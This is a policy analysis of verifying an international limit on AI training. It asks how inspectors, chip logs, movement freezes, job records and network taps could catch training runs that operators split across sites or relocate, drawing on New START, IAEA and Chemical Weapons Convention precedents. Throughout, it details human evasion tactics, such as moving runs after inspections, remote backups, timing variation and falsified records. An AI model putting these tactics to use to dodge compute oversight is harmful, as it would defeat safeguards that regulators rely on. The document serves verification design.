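When the probabilities are small, the chance of detection is roughly the number of visits, times the share of sites involved, times the chance that a visit to an involved site yields proof. With two visits, five of 20 sites involved, and a one-in-five chance of proof, that is 2 × 5/20 × 1/5 = 10%. Spreading a run over five sites protects the operator only if it cuts the chance of proof per visit to less than a fifth of what it would be at a single site. Splitting the model into five pipeline stages could do that, but keeping a full replica and its optimizer state at each site might not.

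Shavit's proposal would store evidence in the chips themselves, so that one chip could prove a violation even if the training run had been spread across several sites. Firmware would interrupt each chip at random moments, copy the part of the model in its memory, and log a short code computed from that copy. Inspectors would later take a random sample of chips, check their serial numbers, look for tampering, and read their logs. The operator would have to produce the training records behind every logged code.

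Suppose a run uses n of a country's C chips, inspectors examine s chips, and x is the chance that a participating chip logged at least one fragment during the period. The chance that inspectors miss the run is approximately

(1 − nx/C)^s.

A training run as large as Google's PaLM (2.6 × 10^24 FLOP) needs about 990 H100s for a month. If each chip logs an entry every ten days on average, 95% of them will log at least one that month. If the country has 100,000 chips, inspectors who examine about 245 a month have a 90% chance of finding at least one that took part. Log entries from before the run crosses the limit don't prove a violation, so Shavit's guarantee covers only runs that go on to reach twice the limit.

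Spreading a run across sites does little to hide it from a check of chip logs, because the run still needs at least as many chips. Moving the run makes it easier to detect, since that leaves logs at both sites. But if several owners each lent a few chips, an audit of any one owner would probably miss the run. Shavit proposes sampling all owners' chips as a single pool. With 10 million chips worldwide, this would take about 300,000 checks a year for a run of PaLM's size. The scheme also depends on security features that many chips already sold don't have.

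### Repeated visits

Suppose the inspectors pick two of the 20 sites at random every month. If the run stays at one site and a visit always proves the violation, the chance of catching it is 72% within a year (1 − 0.9^12) and 92% within two years.

This calculation assumes that the rounds are independent. Moving the run at random would not change the result, because the new site would be as likely to be drawn next as the old one. But an operator who moves the run in response to the visits can make the true figure far lower.

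Moving a run can exploit a predictable inspection schedule. If inspectors visit two of the 20 sites each month without repeats, they are certain to find a stationary run within ten months. But if the run escapes the first month's inspections and then moves to a site they have just visited, it is safe for the other nine months, and the total chance of detection is only 10%. If the inspectors instead draw at random from all 20 sites every month, the run has no safe site to move to. They are no longer certain to find a stationary run, but their chance of detection over ten months is 65%.

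Failures to prove a violation can also be linked across visits. In the five-site example, the one-in-five chance might mean that each visit is a fresh opportunity for the operator to make a mistake. Twelve monthly rounds would then prove the violation with a probability of 71%. But it might mean that there is a 20% chance that the inspectors' methods work against this operator at all. In that case, the probability of proof levels off at 20%, however often the inspectors return.

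### When the operator has notice

If the operator learns which site the inspectors will visit, the run can leave. Let m be the chance that it leaves in time, and r the chance that records or traces prove the violation afterwards. If a visit always succeeds when the run is still there, the chance of detection in one round is

10% × [(1 − m) + m × r].

| Notice and records | m | r | Detection per round |
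|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 0 | – | 10% |
| Long notice, no traces | 95% | 0 | 0.5% |
| Short notice, no traces | 50% | 0 | 5% |
| Long notice, traces half the time | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Short notice, traces half the time | 50% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Long notice, records that always survive | 95% | 100% | 10% |

These values are also invented, but they show that good records can make up for long advance notice of an inspection. If the records last, moving the run can even make it easier to detect. For example, if the run has left proof at four of the 20 sites, two random visits have a 37% chance of reaching at least one of those four.

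A short-notice visit can't stop a run from being moved if a recent copy already exists elsewhere, but it leaves less time to falsify records or to move other work onto the idle chips. Such visits would also be hard to organize. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a scheme of four levels of assurance for AI audits. The highest level combines short-notice visits with hardware checks, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring. The people who proposed the scheme judged the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

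Simultaneous visits matter when few sites could take over the run. If only four of the 20 sites have enough chips for it, inspectors can enter all four at once, and the operator then has to pause the run or continue it much more slowly elsewhere. Random visits are less reliable. If the operator has prepared one spare site, two random visits on the same day have only a 1 in 190 chance of including both the run's site and the spare, and ten visits have a 24% chance.

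When a run is spread across several sites, inspectors can compare sites by visiting many at once. If they enter ten of the 20 sites on the same day, they have an 85% chance of reaching at least two of the five involved in the run. In the original DiLoCo, each site keeps the shared weights from the start of the round, so those sites should have identical copies of a partly trained model. With gossip methods, the copies would differ slightly, but probably far less than two models trained independently.

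A rule against moving data could apply from the moment inspectors name a site. If it prohibited large transfers and the removal of storage drives, inspectors could treat either as a violation without having to show what the data was. The rule would not undo a backup made the week before, which may have been routine. A ban on deleting data is therefore more useful than a ban on copying it, because a copy elsewhere doesn't help the operator hide anything if the original has to stay at the site. An operator might still delete the files and accept the penalty, so the penalty would have to be severe enough to deter this.

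### From suspicion to proof

Inspectors at one site in a dispersed training run may find that its chips are training a model of unknown purpose and that the site steadily exchanges encrypted data with other places. The operator can say that this is a separate run below the limit and that the data is backups. Rahman warns that a regulator who has identified one site may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger training operation.

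Inspectors may not need to prove the connection. An unreported site with more than 16 H100-equivalents already breaks the draft treaty. Even at a smaller site, a few weeks of training would exceed 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which a run must be reported. These violations are less serious than a prohibited run, but they would justify a closer investigation. Proof of a connection matters most at declared sites with an approved run, where both the hardware and the training are lawful if the operator's account is true.

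Inspectors could test that account by rerunning part of the training. In an independent run, each checkpoint follows from the previous one, the training data and the settings, whereas in a replica every synchronization also adds what other sites learned from data this site never processed. If inspectors use only the declared data to repeat a stretch of training that includes a synchronization, their result should differ from the stored checkpoint by far more than the small rounding differences between machines.

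Repeating part of the computation would be manageable. If the example run used five equal sites and synchronized every 100 steps, each site would train for 17 minutes on 7,600 H100s between synchronizations. A cluster of 400 H100s could repeat that interval in a little over five hours. Finding a cluster that both sides trust with secret code and data would be harder, and Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Developers also synchronize separate sites in lawful runs, so a mismatch would prove only that the operator had declared the run falsely. The inspectors would still have to establish the run's total size.

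Baker and colleagues describe what a verifier could do while the evidence is inconclusive, from mild measures to severe ones. It could ask for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. It could inspect more chips, job records and staff at the suspicious site than would be practical at every site. If doubts remained, it could ask for more intrusive access. Automated tests that normally report only whether a site complies could release more detail, and inspectors might eventually read the code. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation, or impose part of a penalty, so that a state could not build up a serious violation from many ambiguous ones.

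The operator might refuse. Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal itself an offense. The inspected state could reply that it was protecting military or commercial secrets, which would sometimes be true. That excuse becomes weaker the less a test reveals, which is a practical reason to develop tests that give only a yes-or-no answer.

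### What finding one site leads to

Rahman argues that challenge inspections are particularly effective against distributed training because evidence from a single site can expose the rest of the operation. There are good reasons to agree. A site has to send its updates somewhere, so its equipment has to store at least one address. The training settings may also include the number of replicas, since the software needs it to calculate an average. Inspectors could then learn that there were 34 sites after visiting only one.

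How quickly the addresses lead inspectors to the other sites depends on the network's layout. If 34 sites pass their updates around a ring, each needs only the addresses of its two neighbors. Inspectors who followed the ring in both directions would need 17 rounds of visits to reach all the others. If every site sends its updates to a central syncer, as in Decoupled DiLoCo, inspectors could go from the first site to the syncer and then to all the others. However, Rahman notes that operators can route traffic through intermediaries, which makes individual sites harder to trace.

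Rahman also points out that asynchronous training can survive the loss of individual sites. If inspectors shut down one of 34 equal sites, the run slows by about 3%. Every other site with a full replica still has the model, so the operator loses no weights and hardly any progress. In a run with pipeline stages, losing a site can interrupt a whole replica, but the remaining replicas can continue.

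A visit can provide good information about a network without doing it much harm. But it warns the operator, who can then change addresses, clear the nearest sites or move the syncer. Rahman therefore recommends coordinating inspections across the suspected network instead of visiting its sites one by one. So inspectors who have found one site may do better to delay their visit until intelligence services have identified more, though the run continues in the meantime. Rahman rates challenge inspections as moderately effective against both states and private groups. That seems fair for dispersed runs, where one visit can supply the first address but other methods have to find most of the sites before the operator reacts.

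## How have arms inspectors dealt with things that can be moved?

Missiles, uranium and chemical weapons can all leave a site before inspectors arrive, so arms control agreements have several rules to prevent this. Owners number each item and report where it goes. Once inspectors name a site, its owner must keep everything in place. Inspectors may also enter several sites at once or guard the exits. These rules depend on an object being in only one place at a time and needing a vehicle to leave. This is true of chips, but an operator can copy checkpoints and send them over a cable.

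### Numbered missiles and frozen bases

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and a combined 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). A state could try to evade such limits by driving surplus missiles away before inspectors arrive, or by showing them the same missile at two bases.

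Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, each side marked every missile and heavy bomber with a unique identifier and could never change it. If a missile was in a launch canister, the canister carried the same identifier, and inspectors had the right to read it.

The owners also had to report movements. START I, the 1991 treaty that preceded New START, gave each side five days to report any change in its declared weapons, including their locations (U.S. State Department, *Notification Protocol*). New START combined such notices with identifiers for all missiles, launchers and bombers. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, this helped inspectors count every one. A missile found at a different base from the one in the records would have needed an explanation.

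A third rule covered the hours before a visit. The inspected side knew a team was coming but not where it would go. The team leader named the site no later than four hours after reaching the point of entry. The base then had one hour to begin a freeze. No missile, mobile launcher or bomber could leave, nor could any container or closed vehicle large enough to hold one. Submarines had to stay in waters marked on a chart, within five kilometers of the base's shoreline. Crews could not open closed silo doors or begin work on warheads, except to deal with an emergency. The freeze lasted until the inspectors had chosen which launchers or bombers to examine, and for those it continued until the inspectors reached them.

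The freeze had gaps. If a base had separate areas, the roads between them did not count as part of the site, so inspectors could not examine a container on one of those roads until it arrived. Inspectors could go straight from one base to another, but their hosts had up to 24 hours to take them there.

These delays are tolerable for missiles, which are hard to lift out of a silo and drive off the base within an hour, but they are much too long for a training run. The example run's 14-terabyte checkpoint would take 37 minutes to send off site over a 100 Gbit/s line at half speed, so the transfer would finish before a New START freeze had to begin.

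### How the inspections ended

New START let the United States and Russia each carry out up to 18 inspections a year, with up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places with only non-deployed ones. Inspectors visited facilities that the owner had declared, or had declared in the past. These were not challenge inspections, which can go to places that the owner has never reported. Both sides paused the visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic, as PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections* recounts. Rahman cites the treaty as a clear precedent for AI inspections, but wrongly writes that the two countries conducted challenge inspections of each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. New START is a good precedent for short-notice visits to declared data centers, but a poor one for searching for hidden ones.

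The visits never resumed. In August 2022 the United States announced that it intended to inspect a site, and Russia refused. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia invoked a clause that lets a state temporarily exempt some facilities, and complained that resuming inspections would give the United States "unilateral advantages". The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Russia formally suspended inspections and data exchanges in February 2023.

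New START expired on February 5, 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Russia promised to respect the old limits for as long as the United States does. In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026) in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article from the state outlet Sputnik, but such a statement does not restore inspections.

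The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) describes the treaty's verification as less costly and complex than START's, which should have made it easier to sustain. Yet inspectors made no visits for nearly six of its fifteen years. Such a gap would be even more harmful to an AI agreement, since the example run takes only three months. An evader who found an excuse to keep inspectors out for that long could finish the run without moving it.

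### Borrowed uranium and borrowed work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with the material they find there. A state that has secretly taken uranium from one plant can hide the shortfall by trucking in uranium from another plant for the visit, which the IAEA calls borrowing. If the inspectors then go to the second plant, they count the same uranium again.

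The most direct method is for inspectors to visit, on the same day, every plant that could lend the material, or to visit them so close together that the owner can't move it between visits. Inspectors also seal containers so that they can later see whether anyone has opened them.

Visiting many plants at once takes a lot of staff. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or little more than two per facility, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a study by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari published by Uppsala University. At some fuel plants, the agency therefore uses short-notice random inspections. The operator regularly files a statement of its stock before learning whether inspectors are coming, and can't alter it later. Inspectors then arrive on a random day and compare the plant's stock with the statement.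 An operator who relied on borrowing would need the borrowed material in place all the time. It is hard to say how often these measures have deterred a diversion, because a state that decides against cheating leaves no evidence.

Similarly, the company in the opening example borrows customers from another site. If inspectors entered both sites at the same time, the same customers could not keep both sets of chips busy. The company would have to leave chips idle, invent work for them, or let the inspectors find the training run.

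Regular filings might carry over to data centers even better than simultaneous visits. Each morning, an operator could file a list of the jobs on its chips and a short code computed from every stored checkpoint. If inspectors named the site at noon, the operator would already be committed to its account of that morning. To hide a run, it would have to file false accounts every day, including days when nobody came. Filing would be little extra work for an honest operator and would make better use of inspectors, whose labor *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies as the main limit on physical inspection.

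### Watching the exits

Inspectors can also stay at a site's gate permanently, which leaves a cheater no notice period to exploit. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let thirty Americans live beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, where for thirteen years they watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

The data center counterpart to the Votkinsk inspections would be a device on the external network connection, like the recording gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The comparison is imperfect because a missile needs a long truck, while an encrypted checkpoint looks much like any other encrypted file.

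The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets inspectors watch a site's exits while they wait to enter, which is meant to stop weapons from leaving. Any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The inspected state receives at least 12 hours' warning before the team lands. Within 12 hours of the landing, it must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can photograph traffic, keep logs and search departing vehicles. Meanwhile, the two sides negotiate over access, and the inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after landing before they can go in. Even with the minimum warning, the state could therefore have five days between the warning and their entry.

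However, inspectors may not search people or private passenger cars leaving the site. This makes sense for chemical weapons, since a militarily useful stock would not fit in an employee's car, but the example checkpoint fits on a few drives in a bag. A data center would need searches of bags and pockets, which its staff would resent, and the searches would have to start as soon as inspectors named the site.

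No state has used this right, so nobody knows how well the exit watch would work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to make formal challenges when a great power protects the suspected violator. They propose that under an AI agreement, unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to accuse another. That would remove one political obstacle, but the inspected state could still refuse entry, as Russia did in 2022.

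### The trucks in Iraq

The best-known attempt to move equipment ahead of inspectors happened in Iraq in 1991. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to disclose its nuclear material and admit IAEA inspectors. Iraq hid its calutrons, machines that use large electromagnets to enrich uranium. American satellite images showed where some of the equipment was. In late June, Iraqi officials kept the inspectors out of a barracks for several days, and the equipment was gone by the time they got in. Soon afterwards, inspectors at a military site near Fallujah saw trucks driving away with it. They photographed the trucks while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

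In July Iraq admitted to the enrichment program. In August the Security Council passed Resolution 707, which forbade Iraq to move or destroy such equipment without notifying the inspectors and getting their consent. This movement freeze was permanent and covered the whole country.

The attempt failed because the magnets were too big to move discreetly, so moving them produced better evidence than leaving them in place would have. An operator who tried to carry away a large cluster would face a similar problem. The example run's 38,000 chips would fill about 4,750 servers at eight chips each. Workers removing and loading one server every fiveminutes, day and night, would need more than two weeks to move them all. An undeclared set of 16 chips, the draft treaty's limit, fills only two servers and could be loaded into a van within an hour.

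An AI training run can be moved over a network, without a convoy like the one inspectors photographed in Iraq. Iraq had also just lost a war and faced a united Security Council. The United States and China, the two states that matter most for AI, are permanent members of the council and could veto a resolution imposing inspections on them.

### Who inspects whom

In most of these cases, either the two rivals inspected each other or an international agency inspected them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and used inspectors from an international institution 5% of the time. Treaties with more members used such inspectors 47% of the time. Mutual visits are fairly easy to arrange between two states but not among a hundred, and a neutral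 agency's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

They conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate. The figures support this only moderately, since more than half of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties had no institutional inspectors. The figures also show what negotiators chose, not how well it worked. If the first agreement is between the United States and China alone, the same data point towards mutual inspection on the New START model.

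Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras, seals and automatic data links, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. For AI, the researchers would rely mainly on continuous monitoring and use visits to follow up anomalies. This is the right order for a training run that can be moved in under an hour, because no inspection team could arrive in time.

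Such an agency would be difficult to staff. Inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart reportedly earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical-weapons agency also limits employment to seven years, so it already loses experienced people.

### A freeze on a data center

A movement freeze for data centers would have to differ from New START's in most details. The table sketches one possible version.

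| Part of the freeze | New START | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Within an hour of naming the site | At once, through a device already on the outside connection |
| What may not leave | Missiles, bombers and anything large enough to hide one | Servers, storage drives of any size, and outgoing data above a set rate |
| What may not begin | Opening silos, work on warheads | Starting large new jobs, deleting files or logs |
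| Exception | Emergencies | Restarts after a fault, urgent services |
| End | When inspectors have chosen and reached their items | When inspectors have secured the stored files and records |

If the site serves text to customers, a cap on its outgoing bandwidth is enough. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so 38,000 H100s running the trillion-parameter model at the speed assumed for the example run could produce at most 19 million tokens a second. At four bytes per token, this is 0.6 Gbit/s. A cap of 0.7 Gbit/s would let every answer through, but even the compact 8-terabyte version of the checkpoint would take more than a day to send. The cap would have to be higher for services that send images or video, and for a mixture-of-experts model, which produces more text with the same chips.

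The same cap would cut the site off from a dispersed run that used Streaming DiLoCo, which needs about 4 Gbit/s. A run that used SparseLoCo would need only 0.3 Gbit/s, so the site could keep taking part, at least if it was not also serving many customers.

Missiles have no backups, so a New START freeze had to cover only the base that inspectors had named. A training run with a recent backup could restart at another site. To prevent that, inspectors could freeze all declared sites together and ban large new jobs at each of them while a team visits one. Monitoring devices could apply this rule at 20 data centers at once, without a team at each. The operator might still have a second copy of the run, but could continue it only at an undeclared site, which the freeze would not cover.

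The exception for faults would need careful drafting because hardware fails often. Rahman notes that Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days when it trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s. That is about one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, so the example run would have about 18 a day. A lawful run must be able to restart after each failure, so the rule should allow the same job to resume on the same chips but forbid it from running at another site.

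### What a freeze would cost a lawful operator

A one-day freeze on all outgoing data from a site of 38,000 chips would waste $1.3 million of hardware time, and the operator would probably lose more than that in business. But if a country with 20 such sites had 18 one-day freezes a year, it would lose only 18 of its 7,300 site-days, or 0.25%. A cap on outgoing data that still let text through would cost far less than a freeze.

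A lawful training run at a single site could continue through a freeze, because its chips exchange data only inside the building. The operator would have to postpone remote backups and keep old checkpoints it would normally delete. Lawful runs across several sites would be disrupted most, unless they used a method such as Decoupled DiLoCo that tolerates the loss of a site. A ban on large new jobs at all sites would also delay projects unrelated to the suspicion, so inspectors could not use it every week.

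Secrecy may matter more to operators than lost hours. Scher and colleagues expect states to insist that inspectors see no military secrets or sensitive user data, and their draft allows less intrusive monitoring of sensitive sites. They worry that other parties might find this unfair. Lighter monitoring would also create a refuge for evaders, who would move a run to the least monitored military data center if they could choose.

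New START protected the host's secrets by limiting what inspectors could learn. The host's escorts took all the photographs, and inspectors could not use their own electronic devices. If the host claimed that a covered object on a missile was not a warhead, an escort measured its neutron radiation. The object passed if the count was no higher than the background count plus four times the square root of the background count, so with a background of 100 the limit was 140. The inspectors learned whether the object was nuclear and very little else. No one has yet built an equally simple test for whether a chip is training a prohibited model.

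## Can the data passing between sites give the run away?

A dispersed run sends updates between its sites throughout training, while a relocated run sends at least one checkpoint, unless someone carries it by hand. A verifier could therefore monitor the data lines as well as the buildings, but researchers appear to disagree about whether this would work. Seferis and Fist conclude that cloud providers could probably detect a run that a developer has split into smaller pieces. Rahman rates the effectiveness of monitoring internet traffic as "very low" against both governments and private groups. Much of the disagreement arises because Seferis and Fist rely on records kept by data centers, while Rahman considers the public internet.

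### Adding up a customer's workloads

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run. In their scheme, each provider identifies its customers and records the chips, duration and data traffic of every job, but not the code or the training data. The providers then share their records of large jobs with one another or with a regulator. Providers already collect most of this information to run their business, but so far they share little of it.

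The procedure first sorts the jobs. Any job the customer declares as training counts as training. For all others, the provider compares three quantities with thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between servers. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as potential training. The threshold for total operations has to be far below the legal limit, because each piece of a split run is small. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24. They argue that disguising a job doesn't help much at this stage, because a customer can add misleading activity but can't remove the computation that training needs.

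The provider then adds up each customer's training and potential training jobs. It always adds jobs that follow one another, but adds simultaneous jobs only if they exchange more than a set amount of data. The five runs of 3 × 10^23 FLOP in the earlier example together exceed the limit of 10^24. They trigger an inspection if one customer runs them in sequence, but if the customer runs them simultaneously, they trigger one only if the provider sees more than the set amount of data passing between them.

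A customer can also trigger an inspection by computing fast enough to reach the limit within about three years. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, that means roughly 1,000 H100s, whatever they are used for. Seferis and Fist accept many false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training and an unnecessary inspection does less harm than a missed run. This is reasonable at 10^26 FLOP, but at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24, the same rule would flag anyone who rented 11 H100s, and inspectors could hardly follow up every case.

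For simultaneous jobs, detection depends on how much data counts as suspicious. Seferis and Fist would set the threshold by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude. The example run takes about 778,000 steps in 90 days, and its gradient fills two terabytes, so the product is about 1.6 million terabytes. Dividing that by 1,000 gives a threshold of 1,600 terabytes, and dividing it by 10,000 gives 160. The table compares both thresholds with the amount of data one of two sites would send.

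| Activity | Data sent in 90 days | Above 1,600 TB? | Above 160 TB? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming DiLoCo, H = 100, 4-bit | 3,900 TB | Yes | Yes |
| SparseLoCo, H = 100, 2% of values | 310 TB | No | Yes |
| Separately trained models, combined once | 2 TB | No | No |
| Lawful run with a remote backup every 1,500 steps | 7,300 TB | Yes | Yes |

The lawful backups produce more traffic than either form of dispersed training. The procedure avoids flagging them only because it counts data passing between two training jobs, and a backup goes to storage. So the provider has to know both how much data is sent and where it goes. That is easy on its own network, but harder if the data passes through another company.

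Seferis and Fist admit that their method would fail if the pieces of a run could train almost independently. They cite research that trained models separately, then combined them as the "experts" of a mixture-of-experts model with some joint training at the end. They doubt that this would work at the frontier, because the experiments were much smaller. They made the same argument about low-communication training, whose test runs were then about a thousandth of frontier size. That argument is weaker now that Covenant-72B has used about 1/140 of the computation estimated for GPT-5.

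Their case is theoretical, and they tested none of it. A system that Huawei's cloud division uses to find slow training jobs provides some evidence that providers can interpret their own records. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren et al., 2025) describes how it works on a platform where the provider can't see its customers' code. The network switches record which machines exchanged data, when, and how much. The software groups chips that communicate with one another into jobs, then uses the sizes and timing of the transfers to work out how each job divides its model and when each training step ends.

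The software identified 19 training jobs on 2,880 chips from one minute of these records, and the chips' users helped confirm the result. However, these users were not hiding anything, and their chips exchanged data at every step over the provider's own fast network. A provider could apply the method to the lines between its sites, but one minute of records would be too short, because the example run's sites exchange nothing for 17 minutes at a time with the original DiLoCo and H = 100.

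Provider records are also much less useful between rival states. Scher and Thiergart object that a verifier dealing with a state effectively faces a single customer, who can break a large workload into smaller ones that look innocent. The state may also own the data centers, in which case the records come from the party under suspicion. The method therefore suits a government regulating companies better than it suits a treaty between the United States and China.

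### Searching the public internet

Rahman considers a harder case, in which the operator owns small undeclared sites and connects them over ordinary internet lines. Encryption hides the contents of most internet traffic, so a monitor can see only its volume and route. In the simulated runs that pass 10^25 FLOP, each site needs less than 40 Mbit/s, which an average American household connection could carry. Seferis and Fist expect monitors to be able to recognize the exchanges by their regular timing, but Rahman points out that the operator can vary the timing without slowing the chips. Rahman calls for more research but thinks evaders have the advantage.

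The comparison with households makes the traffic look more ordinary than it is, because it uses the speed a household's line can reach rather than the amount of data a household actually sends. A site that used 40 Mbit/s around the clock would transfer 13 terabytes a month, which would be unusual for a home. It would be less unusual for one of the many businesses in a country that store video or back up their files.

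The main difficulty is the number of innocent connections, which can make a test that is useful inside known buildings almost useless across a whole country. In an invented example, a country has 100 million internet connections, 34 of which belong to a prohibited run. A test that recognizes all 34 and wrongly flags only one innocent connection in 10,000 would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flagged connection in 300 would belong to the run. If inspectors applied the same test to 2,000 links inside declared data centers, they could expect 0.2 false alarms.

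A government could limit bandwidth instead of monitoring it. Rahman rates such caps as highly effective against private groups, if a government could impose them, but not against states. Rahman still advises against them. Fast connections cost little compared with the chips, and evaders could place their sites among homes, so the government would have to slow everyone's internet far below present speeds.

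### An experiment inside a small cluster

Limits on bandwidth are more practical inside a declared data center, where they affect only the operator. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested such limits in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a project supervised by a member of MIRI's Technical Governance Team. They linked two servers, each with two A100 chips, at 100 Gbit/s. Software on both servers counted the data passing between them and raised an alarm when the rate exceeded 1 megabyte per second.

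The test relies on replicas having to synchronize during training, whereas copies of a model that answer customers' questions have no reason to communicate with one another. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, training needs about 100,000 times as much traffic between groups of chips as inference.

They measured ordinary training with Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, and with a smaller mixture-of-experts model. They then trained Llama with DiLoCo, synchronizing the two servers every 500 steps. For comparison, they ran models that produced text, images and short videos.

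| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo, H = 500 | Bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s, with nothing in between |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Text generation | About 10 kB/s |

DiLoCo cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still at least 150 times the alarm level. Detection depends on how the remaining traffic compares with lawful use, and it was still thousands of times more than text generation produces.

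The experiment was far from realistic. Each server could hold the text model by itself, whereas commercial services often spread one model over dozens of chips that have to communicate. The DiLoCo run was also short. One full update for Llama 3.1 8B is 16 or 32 gigabytes, depending on the number format, so 100 gigabytes covers only a few exchanges. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test newer methods that compress the updates.

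The operator could also falsify the measurements, because the monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe this version as trivial to deceive and unfit for production. The monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds, so they added a second alarm for transfers of more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. A physical limit on the link would be safer than an alarm. With a limit of 1 megabyte per second, sending even a 40-gigabyte SparseLoCo update for the example run would take 11 hours, while the chips need to train for only 17 minutes between exchanges.

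Such a limit would also obstruct lawful work. Before a server can answer questions, someone has to load a model onto it, and loading one exceeded the limit even in the small test. Loading the example model's two terabytes of weights at 1 megabyte per second would take 23 days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or passing each model through a server that the verifier trusts. The trusted server is the better choice against relocation, because an incoming checkpoint looks much like a model being loaded, and a rule that allowed rare bursts would let it in.

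They also did not test reinforcement learning. Most of the computation in that phase is inference, so a developer might improve an existing model considerably while staying under the limit. The same may be true of methods that train only a small fraction of a model's weights.

### How the same traffic can be obvious or invisible

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's result is compatible with Rahman's low rating of internet monitoring, because inside a declared site the verifier knows what the chips are supposed to be doing and can set the alarm level accordingly. A site sending 40 Mbit/s transmits 5 megabytes per second. That is five times the alarm level for two servers that should exchange almost nothing, but less than an average residential connection can carry.

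Even at a declared site, the margin depends on how the operator formats its answers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin allow two bytes per token. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, uses about 250 bytes, because many services send each token separately, wrapped in labels and identifiers. At that size, 16 chips serving customers would send about 6 megabytes per second, slightly more than one of Rahman's training sites. An agreement that relied on traffic volume would therefore need to require a compact format on the monitored links. A verifier could also measure something other than traffic. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, detected undeclared training with a sensor on a chip's supply current.

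Traffic monitoring is a promising way to detect a run dispersed among large declared sites, if the verifier controls the instruments. It is also promising for runs on rented chips, if the providers cooperate and are independent of the developer. It is weak against small undeclared sites, because the verifier has no instruments there and doesn't know which connections to examine.

### When the run leaves in one transfer

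Relocation produces much less traffic than dispersal. The example's 14-terabyte checkpoint has to leave the site only once, and a large data center routinely sends that much data. Cankaya estimates that 200,000 chips serving customers would send about 600 Gbit/s off-site, which adds up to 14 terabytes in three minutes. At the same rate per chip, a site with 38,000 chips would send that much in about 16 minutes.

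A large outbound file stands out if inspectors look at individual transfers, but its size doesn't reveal its purpose. A lawful developer who backs up a training run sends the same kind of file. A company that sends its finished two-terabyte model to seven other sites also transmits 14 terabytes. And if the operator has been making remote backups all along, it doesn't need to send anything unusual on the day inspectors name the site.

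The events before and after a transfer are better evidence than the transfer itself. If training stops at one site, a 14-terabyte file leaves, and a job of similar size starts at another site after the file arrives, relocation is a likely explanation. A verifier needs records from both sites to see this sequence. Seferis and Fist's procedure adds up a customer's consecutive jobs wherever they run, so it doesn't need to identify the file. Relocation between rented sites is therefore easier to detect from job records than from the data line.

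How tokens are packaged also affects movement freezes. A cap of 0.7 Gbit/s is enough for the 38,000-chip site only if each token takes about four bytes. At 250 bytes per token, the site would need 38 Gbit/s, and a cap that high would let the operator send out the checkpoint in 49 minutes. The operator would have to switch to a compact format before the freeze began.

### Recording what crosses the line

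A network tap copies or records the data on a line without interrupting it. Unlike a bandwidth limit, which depends only on the amount of data, a tap can preserve evidence of what the data was. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a design in which taps compute a hash of everything that enters or leaves the site. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.

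Inspectors can later pick a hash and ask the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility, which checks that the data produces the same hash and fits the declared activity. The inspectors learn the result without seeing the data. They can also choose hashes at random. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

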